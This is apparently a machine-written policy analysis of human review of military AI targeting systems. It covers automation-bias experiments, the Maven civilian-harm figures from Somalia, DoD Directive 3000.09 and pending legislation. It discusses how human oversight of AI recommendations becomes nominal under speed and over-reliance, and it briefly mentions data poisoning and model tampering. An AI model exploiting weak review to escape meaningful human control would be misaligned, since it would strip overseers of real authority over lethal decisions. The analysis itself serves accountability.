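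Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to a targeting decision. Participants briefly saw ambiguous pictures, classified each one as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion and then decided whether to launch a simulated drone strike. Although the robot's opinions were random, participants changed their minds in most cases when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

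| Experiment | Accuracy without bad advice | Accuracy with bad advice or a missed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Students watching gauges | 97% (no aid) | 59% |
| Least experienced radiologists | 80% (correct suggestion) | 20% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 82% (correct suggestion) | 45% |
| Simulated drone strikes | 70% (before the advice) | 50% |

None of these experiments used trained targeting staff, and the volunteers in the drone study knew that nobody would die. Military reviewers have more at stake and, ideally, more training. But the machines in the experiments were wrong far more often than most armies would accept. Reviewers of systems in service see long runs of correct output, which gives them more reason to relax.

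Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers trust AI more without making them better at finding mistakes.

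Skitka and colleagues also tested two common remedies. Students made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy, but two-person crews did no better than individuals. Requiring a second person to sign off is therefore weak protection if both people look at the same screen. Requiring a named officer to explain any contradiction they overlooked is a better safeguard, especially if that officer can check another source.

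An assessor can measure how well review works by planting errors, as in a database audit, provided that the reviewers work at their normal pace. A reasonable rule would take one point off a system's total if they catch at least 80% of the errors, two points if they catch at least 95%, and nothing otherwise. The assessor should also count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject, since somebody who rejects everything would catch every planted error. A review that exists only on paper should not lower the total. The scores for time and independent sources already include the conditions that make such a review weak, and a deduction would offset them. Targeting support scores only one point more than the munition, so a one-point deduction for review would make their totals equal.

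The same issue came up on 16 September 2026 at a Washington hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI takes on a larger role in military decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, who came from human rights groups, research organisations and a university. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing did not include a response to the warning from the people who run these systems.

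A simple calculation supports the warning for systems that work at high speed. At Maven's reported maximum rate, spending 15 minutes checking each recommendation would keep 250 people busy at once. A command with 20 reviewers must slow down, check a sample, or approve most recommendations without a real check.

Authentication would also solve only part of the problem, because the outdated entry for the school at Minab would presumably have passed. A supplier who promises fast authentication may therefore be offering protection against tampering but not against a failure to keep records up to date.

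The documents submitted for the record included a newspaper report on a drone that killed three Ukrainians in an attack no person had approved, and Yuval Abraham's article on Lavender, Israel's system for marking suspected militants. Requiring a person's approval would have changed the drone's attack, but it would have changed little about the practice Abraham's sources described, because officers already formally approved each strike.

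### Maven in Somalia

Airwars, which records civilian harm, examined whether AI-supported targeting with human approval reduced civilian deaths in Somalia, as it might have if it made strikes more accurate. The US military introduced Maven's computer vision at an airbase there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which come from the version that The Intercept published on 18 November.

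| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The number of deaths rose by a factor of 3.16, which divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{79}{25}}_{3.16} = \underbrace{\frac{153}{64}}_{2.39} \times \underbrace{\frac{79/153}{25/64}}_{1.32}$$

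Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher rate of deaths per strike.

Even the higher share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence against Maven. The two shares are about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If each strike had the same chance of harming civilians in both periods, a difference at least this large would still occur roughly a quarter of the time. Strikes in the same campaign are not independent, so a difference this large could arise by chance even more often.

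The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed an earlier requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules alone could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed.

The most serious gap is that nobody outside the US government knows which strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. If Maven supported only 10% of the 153 strikes, about 15 strikes would have to account for all 19 additional deaths for Maven to explain the increase. If it supported nearly all of them, a link would be more plausible. The Pentagon has the records for a much better test, which would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

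The analysis therefore does not establish that Maven caused more deaths. It does cast doubt on the claim that such software makes strikes more precise, because those who claim this should have data to support it, and the public data for Somalia does not. It also illustrates why the ranking should include the number of decisions, since civilian deaths can rise if software helps a force to strike more often, even when each strike is no more dangerous than before.

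Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven's detection was correct but the people in the vehicle may have been civilians. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. A test of Maven's detection rate would have counted this as a success, because the vehicle was there. An assessor therefore also has to ask what evidence the system provides about who is inside a vehicle.

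### Which systems current rules cover

Current US rules fit the four-factor ranking better than the five-factor one. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, nor do some autonomous ones, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against fast attacks.

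The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Three of the four systems in the ranking are excluded because they are not weapons: targeting software, a chatbot that drafts intelligence and a warning network. The targeting software ranks first when all five factors count. Other policies apply to these three systems, but the directive does not require senior review of them.

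*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions. An update would help with borderline weapons, such as a drone that finds its own target after an operator has chosen an area. But no definition of a weapon, however precise, will cover software that only recommends targets. The Pentagon would need a separate rule for that software, or a directive that applies to every step from data to strike.

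The Pentagon has an opportunity to write one. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. It does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to consult.

Congress has dealt with tampering more directly. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, it directed the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for its AI systems and to develop security requirements for AI suppliers. The threats named in the act include data poisoning and tampering with models. These provisions are broader than the directive because they apply to decision support as well as weapons, but they do not address neglected records.

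The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further. According to Liang, it would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The records would help investigators find out why a system selected a wrong target. The repository could give assessors a count of how often these systems fail, which they currently lack.

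The draft also calls for tests in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", which suits a munition that scores 5 for outside influence. It gives the task to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two thirds. After such a cut, the office might have to approve systems based on their developers' own tests.

The draft would prohibit using AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. Banning AI from launch decisions would not by itself protect the data that reaches the person who decides. A president could comply with the ban and still act on a false warning, so independent warning sensors matter at least as much as the ban.

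None of this is law yet. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text after the November elections. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated.

The Pentagon's rule for software development is a useful model for the other systems. Since 8 September, staff must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Intelligence reports have no equivalent single rule, although the report on the Chinese ship nearly led to an armed boarding. Treating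 these reports as unverified and recording the model and its sources would take little effort, because software can attach the record automatically.

United Nations work now covers more of the ranking than the US directive does, but with less force. For years, UN discussions of military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons, until General Assembly resolution 79/239 extended them to other military uses in December 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, a report by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists poor data, bias and adversarial attacks among the risks and recommends high national standards of data governance. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for informal UN exchanges scheduled for June 2026, discusses decisions about whom to target, what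 force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians, all of which decision-support software can influence.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in the way a treaty does, and governments disagree about what counts as military. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that some armed forces also guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver disaster relief. A recognition model built for a battlefield may therefore be used at a border crossing, where nearly everyone is a civilian and the rules of war may not apply. An assessor should score that use separately, because the share of correct flags, the possible harm and the time available for a check will all differ.
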